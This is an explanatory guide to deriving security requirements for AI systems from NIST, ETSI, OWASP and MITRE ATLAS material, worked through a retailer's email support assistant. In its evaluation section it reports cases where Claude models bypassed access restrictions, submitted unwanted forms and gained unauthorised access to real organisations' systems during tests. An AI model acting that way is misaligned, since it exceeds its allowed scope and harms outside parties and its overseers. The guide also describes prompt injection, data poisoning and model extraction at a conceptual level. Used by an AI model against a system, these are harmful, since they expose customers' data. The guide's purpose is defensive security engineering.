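# Deriving cybersecurity requirements for AI systems from threat landscapes, lifecycle models and NIST frameworks

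## What a cybersecurity requirement for an AI system is

A cybersecurity requirement for an AI system is a checkable statement of what the system, or a party responsible for it, must do or prevent under stated conditions. An AI system here means one or more models together with the data, software, hardware, interfaces and permissions through which people use them. Organisations need such requirements when they build an AI system, buy one or connect one to their own records. They can derive these requirements from published catalogues of attacks, models of the AI lifecycle, and the frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

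"The assistant shall be secure against prompt injection" is a wish. Nobody can try every text that an attacker might write, so no test could show that the sentence holds, and it leaves open what would count as a breach. Compare this:

> While preparing a reply to an email from outside the company, the support assistant shall retrieve order records only for the customer whose account matches the sender's verified address. Testers send 400 emails containing instructions to fetch other customers' records. The system passes if the order database returns none of those records.

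This requirement specifies a system, a condition (an outside email), a limit (one customer's records) and a test with a threshold, so a developer can build to it and a tester can tell whether a system fails it. The figure of 400 is only an illustration; the right number depends on how sure the organisation wants to be.

### The basic terms

Suppose the assistant belongs to an online retailer whose customers email about their orders. A small classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, picks out emails that look like refund fraud and automatically asks the senders for proof of purchase. A language model reads the other emails, looks up the orders and drafts replies for an employee to approve. Every month the retailer retrains the classifier on employees' latest decisions about which claims were honest.

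An *asset* is something of value that an attack could harm. The retailer's assets include the order records, the old emails used for training, the key that opens the order database and the classifier's weights (the numbers set during training). A *threat* is a way in which someone or something could harm an asset. For example, a stranger could send an email whose text causes the assistant to put another customer's home address into a reply. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit. The retailer's system has a vulnerability if the assistant can read every order in the database when it needs only one.

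A *risk* is a threat rated by how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, uses the term in much the same sense. It doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. The retailer therefore has to decide this for itself, and the thresholds in its requirements reflect its decision.

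The remaining terms concern the response. A *security outcome* is a result the organisation wants, stated without specifying how to reach it, such as "only people and processes that need an order record can read it". A *control* is a technical or organisational safeguard, such as least privilege, which gives each user and process only the access its task needs. Many security specifications consist of controls copied from a catalogue, which are easily mistaken for requirements. But "apply least privilege" would fit a payroll system equally well. The developer would have to guess which records the assistant may read and when, and the tester would have nothing to measure. The specimen requirement above specifies what least privilege means for this assistant in this situation.

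Security specialists usually sort harm by the property it damages. *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can read a piece of information. It is lost when an address leaks. *Integrity* means that nobody without permission can alter the information or make the system misbehave. It is lost when a draft promises a refund that nobody owes. *Availability* means that legitimate users get timely and reliable access. It is lost when an email gives the language model a long, pointless task that stalls the queue of drafts.

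Specialists in attacks on AI tend to write "privacy" where other security people write "confidentiality", and Vassilev and colleagues do the same. They also add another aim that attackers of generative AI may have, *misuse enablement*, which means getting around the limits the owner has put on the system's use. Someone who gets the retailer's assistant to write a scam letter hasn't stolen records or interrupted service, but the retailer would still want to prevent it.

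### Four kinds of attack

In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A fraud ring could send the retailer months of honest refund claims that all contain one odd phrase, until the classifier learns to associate the phrase with honest claims.

*Evasion* means crafting an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. For example, a fraudster might reword a false claim until a classifier accepts it as honest, without changing the classifier itself.

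*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the model's user, and indirect when the text arrives in a document or message that the model reads, such as a customer's email.

In *model extraction*, an attacker learns a model's weights or behaviour by querying it. A fraudster could submit thousands of emails, note which ones trigger the request for proof, and use the results to train a copy of the classifier. They could then use the copy to practise evading the classifier in private.

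The four attacks require very different things of the attacker. Poisoning requires some control over the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues call it difficult to mount in the real world for that reason, though they list real cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. In the same year, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of release because users had poisoned it through conversation. Both systems kept learning from the public after release, as the retailer's classifier does every month. Indirect prompt injection requires much less, because the attacker only has to put text where the model will read it, and anyone with an email address can do that to a support assistant.

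### What differs from ordinary software

The retailer's classifier learned its behaviour from examples, so a programmer can't trace a rejected claim to a particular line of code, as they could in an ordinary program. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), describes the behaviour and vulnerabilities of AI as more opaque, more dependent on context and harder to predict than those of other computer systems. Flaws are also harder to find, verify and diagnose. People writing requirements therefore have to rely less on reading the code and more on testing. The training data also needs its own protection, because anyone who alters it can change how the model behaves.

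A second difference is that language models receive instructions and data through one channel. The retailer's directions ("draft a polite reply") and the customer's email reach the model as a single stretch of text, and nothing in it reliably marks where the retailer's directions end. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately, but language models have no equally firm separation. Developers can train a model to rank the designer's instructions above outside text, or label the outside text as untrusted. Both measures help, but neither gives full protection.

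Failures are also statistical. The same model may ignore a planted instruction in one wording and follow it in another, so a test measures a failure rate, whereas a test of ordinary code can often give a yes or no. Attackers can exploit even a low rate by trying repeatedly. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system whose failure rate is tolerable with honest customers can therefore be nearly defenseless against one persistent attacker. A real attacker, who learns from each attempt, should succeed more often than in this calculation.

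The last difference is in how weaknesses are repaired. Engineers usually fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty line and shipping a patch, but a weakness in a model often isn't confined to one part that can be corrected separately. According to Megas and colleagues, some vulnerabilities are inherent to the model or to the data and infrastructure behind it. Retraining may help, though Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) survived later fine-tuning and even extra safety training. Most known defences, they add, are supported by observation rather than proof, and training a model to resist attack can make it less accurate on normal inputs.

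Their advice is to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output. The example requirement does this by limiting what the order database returns, and a few lines of ordinary code outside the model can enforce that limit whatever query the model produces. But an access check won't stop the model from promising the right customer the wrong refund. For that harm, the retailer has to rely on the employee who approves the drafts, a tolerable failure rate, or both.

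The older threats remain. An attacker who steals an employee's password or breaks into the server doesn't need clever emails. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so a team that worked only from their catalogue would miss them.

### Four NIST documents

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) is a guide to managing the risks of AI, including security risks. The *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* lists security outcomes for any organisation, whether or not it uses AI. *SP 800-53* is a catalogue of controls from which an organisation picks safeguards to achieve those outcomes. *AI 100-2 E2025*, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, names and classifies the attacks specific to AI and describes the known defences and their limits.

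NIST's frameworks are loosely connected. The AI RMF refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework, among other tools, for cybersecurity risks. Two further NIST projects are meant to tighten the links. The draft Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, applies the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes to AI. The other project is a series of overlays, which are sets of SP 800-53 controls selected and adapted for particular kinds of AI system. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists AI 100-2 among the documents the overlays will draw on. The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they may not go far enough for an organisation that also worries about misuse.

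Of the four documents, the AI RMF, the Cybersecurity Framework and AI 100-2 are voluntary for the private sector and bind nobody by themselves. US law and a companion federal standard, FIPS 200, require federal agencies to apply the controls in SP 800-53 to their information systems, except national security systems. This duty extends to contractors who run systems on an agency's behalf. Other organisations may choose whether to use the catalogue, unless a contract or a regulator requires it. The retailer has this choice, and could also write selected controls into its contract with the company that supplies the language model, which would bind the supplier to them.

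No document in this group could contain a finished requirement for the retailer's assistant, because each was written without knowledge of the assistant's order database or monthly retraining, so someone has to derive the requirements.

### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

Readers who look up these documents will also meet the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with these terms. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), explains that the order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory material from then on. It does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or earlier publications.

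The order adopts the definition of AI already in US law, so the new term covers the same technology as the old one. That may change, as *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Meanwhile, the term is easy to misunderstand, because an "SI system" in a federal document may be a spam filter, while people in the AI industry generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

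NIST renamed its overlays project on 20 October 2026, from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems), and stated that it had not altered earlier documents. On the project's page, NIST now calls the Cyber AI Profile the *Cyber SI Profile*, but the draft itself still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the old and new terms side by side on the websites of the State and Energy Departments. Searches for current guidance should therefore use both names, and a requirement that cites a NIST document should give the title under which NIST issued it.

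### The steps of the derivation

The team that derives the requirements keeps a *trace*, a record that links each one back through control, outcome and risk to the threat and the asset behind it, and forward to its test. The work runs in this order:

1. Fix the boundary of the system, the phases of its life from design to retirement, and the assets in each phase.
2. Select the threats that apply from published threat landscapes, such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.
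3. Rate each threat by likelihood and harm, which turns the list of threats into a list of risks.
4. Choose the security outcomes that would bring the unacceptable risks down, using the Cybersecurity Framework.
5. Select controls from SP 800-53 that can deliver those outcomes, and adapt them to the system.
6. Write each requirement with its conditions, its limit and its acceptance criterion, the test and threshold that decide whether the system meets it.
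7. Compare the result with published baseline requirements, such as the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, to find what the derivation missed.
8. Test the system against the requirements, and revise them when the system, its uses or the known attacks change.

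## Setting the system boundary, the lifecycle phases and the assets

The first step of the derivation produces a diagram and a table. The diagram shows which parts belong to the AI system, how data move between them and who runs each one. The table lists the assets in each lifecycle phase. An asset missing from the table will be missing from the rest of the trace, because analysts select threats only to listed assets.

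### Drawing the boundary

A workable rule is to include everything the model can read, change or call, and everything that can change the model's behaviour. For the retailer, the rule takes in the mailbox, the classifier, the language model, the order database, the screen on which employees approve drafts, and the monthly retraining job. It leaves out payroll. The team then works in this order:

1. Draw the data flows. Follow each input until someone deletes it or it leaves the company. A customer's email goes to the classifier, then to the language model along with the retailer's instructions. The model's output becomes a database query, records come back, and a draft goes to an employee. There is also a slower flow, in which the employee's verdict on a refund claim joins the training set and alters next month's classifier. A diagram of one email's journey from arrival to reply would miss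 it, and data poisoning would arrive by that route.
2. Mark where trust changes, meaning the points where data that a less trusted person could have written reach a part that acts on them. Incoming mail is the obvious one. Another lies between the language model and the order database. Both sit inside the system, but the sender of the email may have shaped the query, so the code in front of the database has to check it like a stranger's.
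3. Name the party that runs each part, and the person there who can change it. If two people give different answers, the team should settle the matter before going on.
4. List the assets, phase by phase.

The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) draws the system boundary around the infrastructure that hosts the model. This infrastructure needs a formal authorisation to operate. The model does not need its own, but assessors examine it, and their evidence goes into the file for the whole system. This approach makes sense for a retailer too, because the harm a bad output can do depends on the access the surrounding software gives the model.

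DoD also requires an agreement for every connection to a system outside the boundary. The agreement sets out how the two systems interact and with what authority, partly so that defenders don't mistake the AI system's activity for an attack. If the retailer's assistant also looked up parcels in a courier's system, that system would stay outside the boundary, and the agreement would list the permitted queries.

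### Choosing the phases

Published lifecycle models differ in how finely they divide a system's life. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, has five phases, which ETSI maps to stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms and concepts. NIST (2026) uses three in the draft outline of its overlay for predictive AI (models that forecast or classify). RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has four. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on machine learning into narrower phases, including data collection, training, testing and inference (using the trained model).

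| Lifecycle model | Phases | What the team may have to separate or add |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, in ETSI's mapping | Design and development; deployment; operations and monitoring; retirement | Data collection, training and testing, which share the first stage |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Design; development; deployment; maintenance; end of life | Labelling, fine-tuning and testing, all within development |
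| DoD guide | Design and develop; deploy and use; monitoring; decommissioning | Data preparation, training and testing, all within the first phase |
| NIST draft overlay | Training; deployment; maintenance; plus a "continuous" label | Data collection, evaluation and retirement, which have no stage |
| RAND | Design; develop; deploy; operate | Fine-tuning and evaluation, within develop; retirement, which has no stage |
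| Foundjem and colleagues | Data collection, training, testing and inference, among others | Little for data collection, training and testing, which are already separate |

A coarse lifecycle model can leave out the people who do the work. The labels in the retailer's training data come from customer service staff, who may not know about the retraining job. A team with a single "training" phase would probably secure the training server and overlook the approval screen where the labels originate. A coarse model can also omit fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples. Fine-tuning often happens after a model has entered service, so a team that checks requirements only during "development" may never apply them to it. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests.

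Retirement is the easiest phase to forget because planning it rarely feels urgent. DoD's disposal list covers the model's data, weights, test results, containers (packaged copies of the software and what it needs to run) and web applications. RAND has no retirement stage but lists decommissioning among its safeguards, under design and operation. That can work if someone is responsible for the task. Otherwise the retailer may replace its assistant and leave the old one's database key active for years.

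A lifecycle model with more stages takes more work to use. RAND lists 15 families of controls, 11 of which appear in all four of its lifecycle stages. A team that had to explain how each of those 11 applies in every stage would write 44 entries. With ten stages, it would write 110, many of them nearly identical, and would have to revise them whenever the system changed.

A lifecycle phase is worth listing separately when the party doing the work, the system's permissions or the assets change. By that test, most teams need only seven phases: design, data collection, training, evaluation, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Labelling is part of data collection, and fine-tuning is part of training. But if the retailer paid an outside firm to label its emails, labelling would justify an eighth phase.

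DoD points out that these phases need not occur in sequence. The retailer's classifier returns to data collection and training every month while it remains in service, so the requirements for those phases also apply every month. NIST's "continuous" label is worth using for safeguards that always apply. NIST uses it for least privilege, which avoids repeating that control under each phase.

### Why evaluation needs its own phase

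In October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a form it shouldn't have and worked around access restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

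Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its partner. Naming who is responsible for each part of the system, including its network settings, is meant to prevent such misunderstandings.

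In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a correct configuration wouldn't have been enough, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. This was its normal practice for such tests at the time, but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The missing requirement concerned whether the evaluation should have internet access at all, and under what supervision.

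Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the most useful evidence for choosing lifecycle phases because it reports a gap in the company's own security work. In a large security drive that began in April, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It concluded that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

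Evaluation meets all three criteria for a separate phase. An outside party may run the evaluation. The permissions differ because testers measuring a model's hacking ability switch off safeguards that protect the released model, so a requirement to keep those safeguards on can't apply during evaluation. The assets also differ, since they include the test environment, its keys and sometimes an unreleased model.

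Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to isolate test environments by default. The only connection out of the environment should lead to the model's own interface, with the access keys stored elsewhere. Evaluators should check this setup before every evaluation, give the model explicit limits, and run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends any run that breaks those limits. They should also confirm that each challenge is solvable, because models that can't complete a task often look for a way around it. These measures address only part of the problem, because Anthropic also attributes the incidents to the models' reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which network rules don't correct.

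A team could put the same requirements under development, where ETSI places testing, but it would have to remember to do so. ETSI requires separate, access-controlled environments for development and model tuning. Its testing provisions cover who tests, what they examine and who receives the findings, but not isolating the test environment. A team that worked through the provisions one by one could therefore miss the weakness that Anthropic found.

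Foundjem and colleagues offer only weak statistical support. They rank testing among the phases that attackers target most, with inference, training and data collection, but 55 of their 93 threats come from research papers, so the ranking partly reflects what researchers like to study. Machine-learning papers also often use "test time" for any use of a finished model, so the count for testing may include attacks on deployed systems.

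The retailer faces a milder version of the same problem. If its testers sent their 400 malicious emails to an assistant connected to the live order database, each failure would expose a real customer's record to them, and a careless click could send a test reply to a real person. Invented records and a blocked outgoing mailbox would prevent both. If employees try an unreleased assistant on real work, however, it has real permissions, and the team should apply the deployment requirements to it. Anthropic's October cases included internal use.

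### How the boundary moves with the supplier

ETSI divides responsibility by role. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system, *system operators* run it within their own infrastructure, and *data custodians* control data permissions and integrity. One organisation can hold several roles, and the retailer holds all three for its classifier. For the assistant, the supplier is the developer of the language model, and the retailer is also a developer because it built the system around that model.

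When the retailer rents a model through an interface, the weights and the servers stay with the supplier. The retailer keeps the prompts, the order database, the assistant's permissions and the approval step. Every request sends customers' emails and order details to the supplier, so the contract has to cover how long the supplier keeps them, who can read them and whether the supplier may train on them. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, because a new version can respond differently to the same malicious email.

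If the retailer buys a copy of the model and runs it on its own servers, the weights, the serving software and most of the logs fall inside the boundary, and the retailer becomes responsible for protecting and patching them. The contract still has to cover what only the supplier knows, such as where the training data came from and what its testers found. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file, for the model components they hand over. A matching hash shows that the retailer has the file the supplier released, but not that the supplier's training data was clean.

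Fine-tuning adapts the model, so it makes the retailer a developer of the model as well. The asset list must now include the fine-tuning examples and the altered weights. The supplier's test results are for the original model, so the retailer has to test the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuning runs on the supplier's computers, the examples cross the system boundary too, and the retailer and supplier should agree in the contract who may use the resulting weights.

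Training in-house, as with the classifier, puts nearly everything inside. Contracts still matter for cloud services, purchased data, software libraries and any outside labellers.

The retailer can use ETSI's wording to decide which terms to negotiate first. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers to tell system operators about threats they can't resolve, provide security updates where possible, and explain how and where they use and store data. It only recommends that they share test findings, keep a log of changes to system prompts, and help operators respond to model changes, for instance through previews or versioned interfaces, which let customers stay on a known version for a while. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement without giving the retailer its test results or an early look at a changed model. If the retailer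 depends on either, the contract has to require it.

Other duties stay with the deployer regardless of the contract. ETSI's provisions require the system operator to investigate its supplier, run its own tests before deployment, limit the permissions it grants, and log what the system and its users do.

DoD tells its organisations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves and to write those standards into contracts. A retailer has less bargaining power, and a large model supplier may offer it only standard terms, in which case the retailer has to add protection on its own side of the boundary. It could remove addresses from the text before sending it to the model, or run a fixed set of test emails every day to detect unannounced changes to the model. If neither is good enough, it needs another supplier.

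### The asset inventory

ETSI requires developers, system operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on and connect to one another. The table below is an inventory for the retailer and shows which property to protect first for each asset, though the other properties still matter. These priorities depend on the system. If the classifier used openly published weights, for example, their integrity would matter more than their confidentiality.

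| Phase | Asset | Protect first | What a loss could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Approved list of the assistant's permissions | Integrity | Someone adds access to all orders, and developers build it in |
| Data collection | Old customer emails | Confidentiality | Names and addresses leak |
| Data collection | Employees' verdicts on refund claims | Integrity | False claims enter the training set as honest ones |
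| Training | Training code and software libraries | Integrity | A tampered library plants a backdoor |
| Training | Classifier weights | Confidentiality | A fraudster practises evasion on a stolen copy |
| Evaluation | Test emails and pass marks | Confidentiality | A fraudster learns which wordings the testers try |
| Evaluation | Test environment's network settings | Integrity | A test reaches live systems |
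| Deployment | System prompt (the retailer's standing instructions) | Integrity | One edit changes every reply |
| Deployment | Retrieval store (documents the assistant searches before replying) | Integrity | A false returns policy appears in hundreds of drafts |
| Deployment | Order records and the database key | Confidentiality | A stranger reads customers' orders |
| Deployment | Assistant's live permissions | Integrity | The assistant gains the power to issue refunds |
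| Deployment | Queue of drafts | Availability | Customers wait days for a reply |
| Maintenance | Logs of prompts, queries and drafts | Confidentiality | Copied order records leak |
| Maintenance | Last classifier version known to work | Availability | The retailer can't undo a poisoned update |
| Retirement | Old weights, data copies and active keys | Confidentiality | A discarded server exposes them |

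Listing the assets again by technical layer helps to catch ordinary ones that a list by phase misses. Foundjem and colleagues use five layers: data, software, storage, system and network. Going through them would remind the retailer to add its backups, servers and firewall. But their examples don't include prompts or logs, so the team needs both lists.

Teams often leave prompts out of the asset inventory because they look like settings. A developer may be able to edit the system prompt in a web form without the review that a code change would get, although the edit can alter the assistant's behaviour just as much. ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers prompts as well as models and datasets. Retrieval stores lack a clear owner because the staff who write the returns policy, for example, may not know that a model reads it, and the engineers may assume that any company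 document is safe.

Logs can expose protected data because they copy it from other assets. The retailer might restrict the order database to a few accounts while its logs, which contain the same addresses, remain open to every engineer who fixes faults. Deleting the logs early would hinder investigators, who need them after an attack. The inventory should therefore record what each log contains, who can read it and how long the retailer keeps it.

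Evaluation sets often sit in a shared folder, and their loss can go unnoticed. If someone copies the test emails into the training data, the classifier may score well because it has already seen their wording, and still fail on new emails.

The most serious omission from an inventory is the permissions given to an agent, a model that takes actions through other software. If the inventory lists "language model" but not "can read every order", a team working from it would have no reason to consider a leak of the whole database. The entry should name each system the agent can reach, the actions it can take there, the account it uses and the person who can withdraw the access. ETSI requires developers and operators to apply least privilege to these permissions and to assess their risks, which they can't do without such a list.

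## Selecting threats from published threat landscapes

The second step of the derivation is to work out how the assets in the inventory could be harmed. A team can start from threat landscapes, which are public catalogues where security researchers have collected hundreds of attacks on AI systems. The team selects the attacks its own system is vulnerable to and records them in a *threat register*. Each entry links one asset and one lifecycle phase to one way of doing harm.

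Using a published threat catalogue saves work and makes the result easier to defend to an auditor. But the catalogue will lack any threats its compilers overlooked, so a team should know how the compilers chose the entries.

### The main catalogues

The practice of listing assets by lifecycle phase before looking for threats owes much to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (December 2020) set out a generic AI lifecycle, sorted assets into groups such as data, models, people and tools, and mapped threats to them. These threats include accidents, malfunctions and outages as well as attacks. The report predates ChatGPT by two years, so it is now more useful as a checklist of assets than as a list of attacks. ENISA has since published guidance on good practice in its *Multilayer Framework*. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence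 Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of public sources on attacks against AI, describes the framework as an outline of the AI lifecycle with matching security measures and notes that ENISA keeps no repository of vulnerabilities.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS lists *tactics*, an attacker's goals at each stage, such as a first foothold, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving them, such as prompt injection. Its case studies show which techniques people combined against a particular system. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains that 14 of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The two new ones are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a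 copy to practise on.

ATLAS changes quickly. In September 2025, it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Release 2026.05, published on 27 May 2026, has 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), or about 170 entries with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. The number of techniques grew by about half in eight months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now issues a release every month. A threat register can therefore go out of date even if the system stays the same.

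Since September 2025, MITRE has also given techniques a maturity level. *Feasible* means researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it has worked on a realistic system in an exercise, such as one run by a red team (testers who play the attacker). *Realized* means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

AI 100-2 E2025, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is instead based on a literature review, expert consultation and the authors' own research, according to the OECD's directory of AI policies. It covers predictive and generative AI separately and sorts attacks by the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, the access needed and the attacker's knowledge of the model. In a *white-box* attack, for example, the attacker has the model's weights, while in a *black-box* attack they see only its inputs and outputs. These distinctions make the taxonomy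 the most useful of the catalogues for deciding whether an attack is possible against a given system. The 2025 edition also numbers the attacks. Vassilev said in a presentation that this lets people refer to them precisely and helps companies build products that check compliance.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of ten risks for language models and another ten for agents. The language model list covers a model used as a component of an application. The agent list, first published in December 2025, covers a model that uses tools, keeps memories and has effects elsewhere. The retailer needs both lists because its assistant queries a database without anyone approving the query.

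Hundreds of practitioners vote on OWASP's list of language-model risks. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP also sorted records of real incidents and gave them a quarter of the weight (Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). The top three risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which roughly means giving a model more power than its task needs. These entries are broad and can overlap. For example, a single email can involve both prompt injection, which is a method, and disclosure, which is a result.

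### One attack across the catalogues

Each catalogue places the email that makes the assistant reveal another customer's address differently.

| Catalogue | Closest entry | What the team can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2020 | None by this name, which dates from 2022 | The kinds of asset at stake |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | What the attacker does before and after |
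| AI 100-2 E2025 | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection | What the attacker must control, and which defences exist |
| OWASP, language models | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection, leading to LLM02:2026, Sensitive Information Disclosure | How practitioners rank it, and advice for developers |
| OWASP, agents | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | What changes when the model can act |

The team should enter this attack once and list all the references beside it. Five separate entries would make the register look more thorough than it is, because all five would describe the same email.

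Sometimes, though, one catalogue entry stands for several threats. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a proposal for a threat-modelling tool, matches ATLAS techniques to an early OWASP list and places prompt injection under four tactics, including initial access and persistence (keeping a foothold over time). If the retailer lets the assistant search old emails for similar complaints, an instruction planted in one of them could affect replies months after that email arrived. This threat deserves to be listed separately, because a defence that inspects only incoming mail wouldn't stop it.

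References to published threats need an edition as well as a number. In the OWASP list that Jedrzejewski and colleagues used, LLM07 meant insecure plugin design. In 2025 it meant system prompt leakage, and in 2026 it means misinformation. A tester working from a register that cites only "LLM07" could test for the wrong threat. Names also change. In 2025, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

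OWASP has made some of this matching easier with an appendix in the 2026 edition that maps its ten risks to fixed versions of nine other frameworks. According to Invicti, these include ATLAS, ATT&CK and the agent list, but not NIST AI 100-2. A team that wants NIST's attack numbers in its trace has to match those entries itself.

### The selection procedure

The team works through the inventory one row at a time:

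1. Collect every catalogue entry that could affect the asset in that phase. At this point it's better to collect too many than too few.
2. Write down the preconditions of each attack: where the attacker must stand, what they must know and what the system must do for the attack to work.
3. Compare the preconditions with the data-flow diagram, and drop the entry only if the diagram shows that one of them can't hold.
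4. Record the reason for dropping it, the fact about the system on which the reason depends, and the change that would reopen the question.
5. Rewrite each surviving entry in the system's own terms, and merge duplicates.

The team can start with the three attacker positions used in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026). A supply-chain attacker can alter the libraries, models or other parts that go into the system. An interface attacker can only send requests, as any user can. An insider already has permission to read or change data.

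The table shows some of the retailer's decisions.

| Candidate attack | Precondition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection against order records | A stranger's text reaches the model | Keep. Any email meets the condition |
| Poisoning of the refund verdicts | The attacker can influence training examples | Keep. The monthly retraining uses real claims |
| Extraction of the classifier | The attacker can see its decisions | Keep. An automatic request for proof reveals them |
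| Backdoor in the rented language model | The attacker can reach the supplier's training process | Keep, and cover it in the contract |
| Instructions hidden in images | The model reads images | Drop. It accepts only text. Reopen if the retailer starts accepting photos of damaged goods |
| Prompt that copies itself from model to model | The output reaches another model besides the attacker's | Drop. Replies go only to the person who wrote. Reopen if the assistant starts writing to couriers |

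A hurried team could easily drop extraction because the classifier has no public API, even though a fraudster needs only an email account to attempt it. Preconditions should therefore describe what the attacker must be able to learn or do, rather than the tools used in the published example.

Another mistake is to drop a threat at this stage because it seems unlikely, since it then never gets rated. The team should assess likelihood in the next step, where it can rate every threat on the same scale and someone can challenge the rating.

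A team can drop a threat because of a fact about the system, but not because a safeguard already protects against it. If the database already refuses to return other customers' records, for example, the team may feel safe dropping the threat that an assistant will ask for them. The trace would then contain no reason for the safeguard, and a later developer might remove it to make the assistant faster. The team should keep the threat in the register and note the safeguard beside it.

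A finished entry might read:

Order records are at risk during deployment because anyone who can email the support address could include text that causes the assistant to query another customer's orders and put the result in a draft. The attack requires an assistant that reads outside email and can query orders beyond the sender's own. The references for this threat are AML.T0051.001 (ATLAS 2026.05), NISTAML.015, LLM01:2026 and ASI01.

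### Looking beyond the catalogues

The catalogues contain nothing about the retailer's refund rules or its approval screen. To find threats that depend on such details, the team needs a method that starts from the system itself.

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, takes its name from six kinds of threat. The analyst goes through the data-flow diagram and considers each kind at every person, process, data store and connection. One pass over the retailer's diagram might produce this:

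| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger forges a customer's email address and asks about "my" order |
| Tampering | Changing something without permission | Someone edits the returns policy in the retrieval store |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee denies approving a refund, and the log shows only a shared account |
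| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong person | An engineer reads customers' addresses in the logs |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Someone floods the mailbox until the retailer exhausts its model budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | An email steers the assistant into using its access to all orders |

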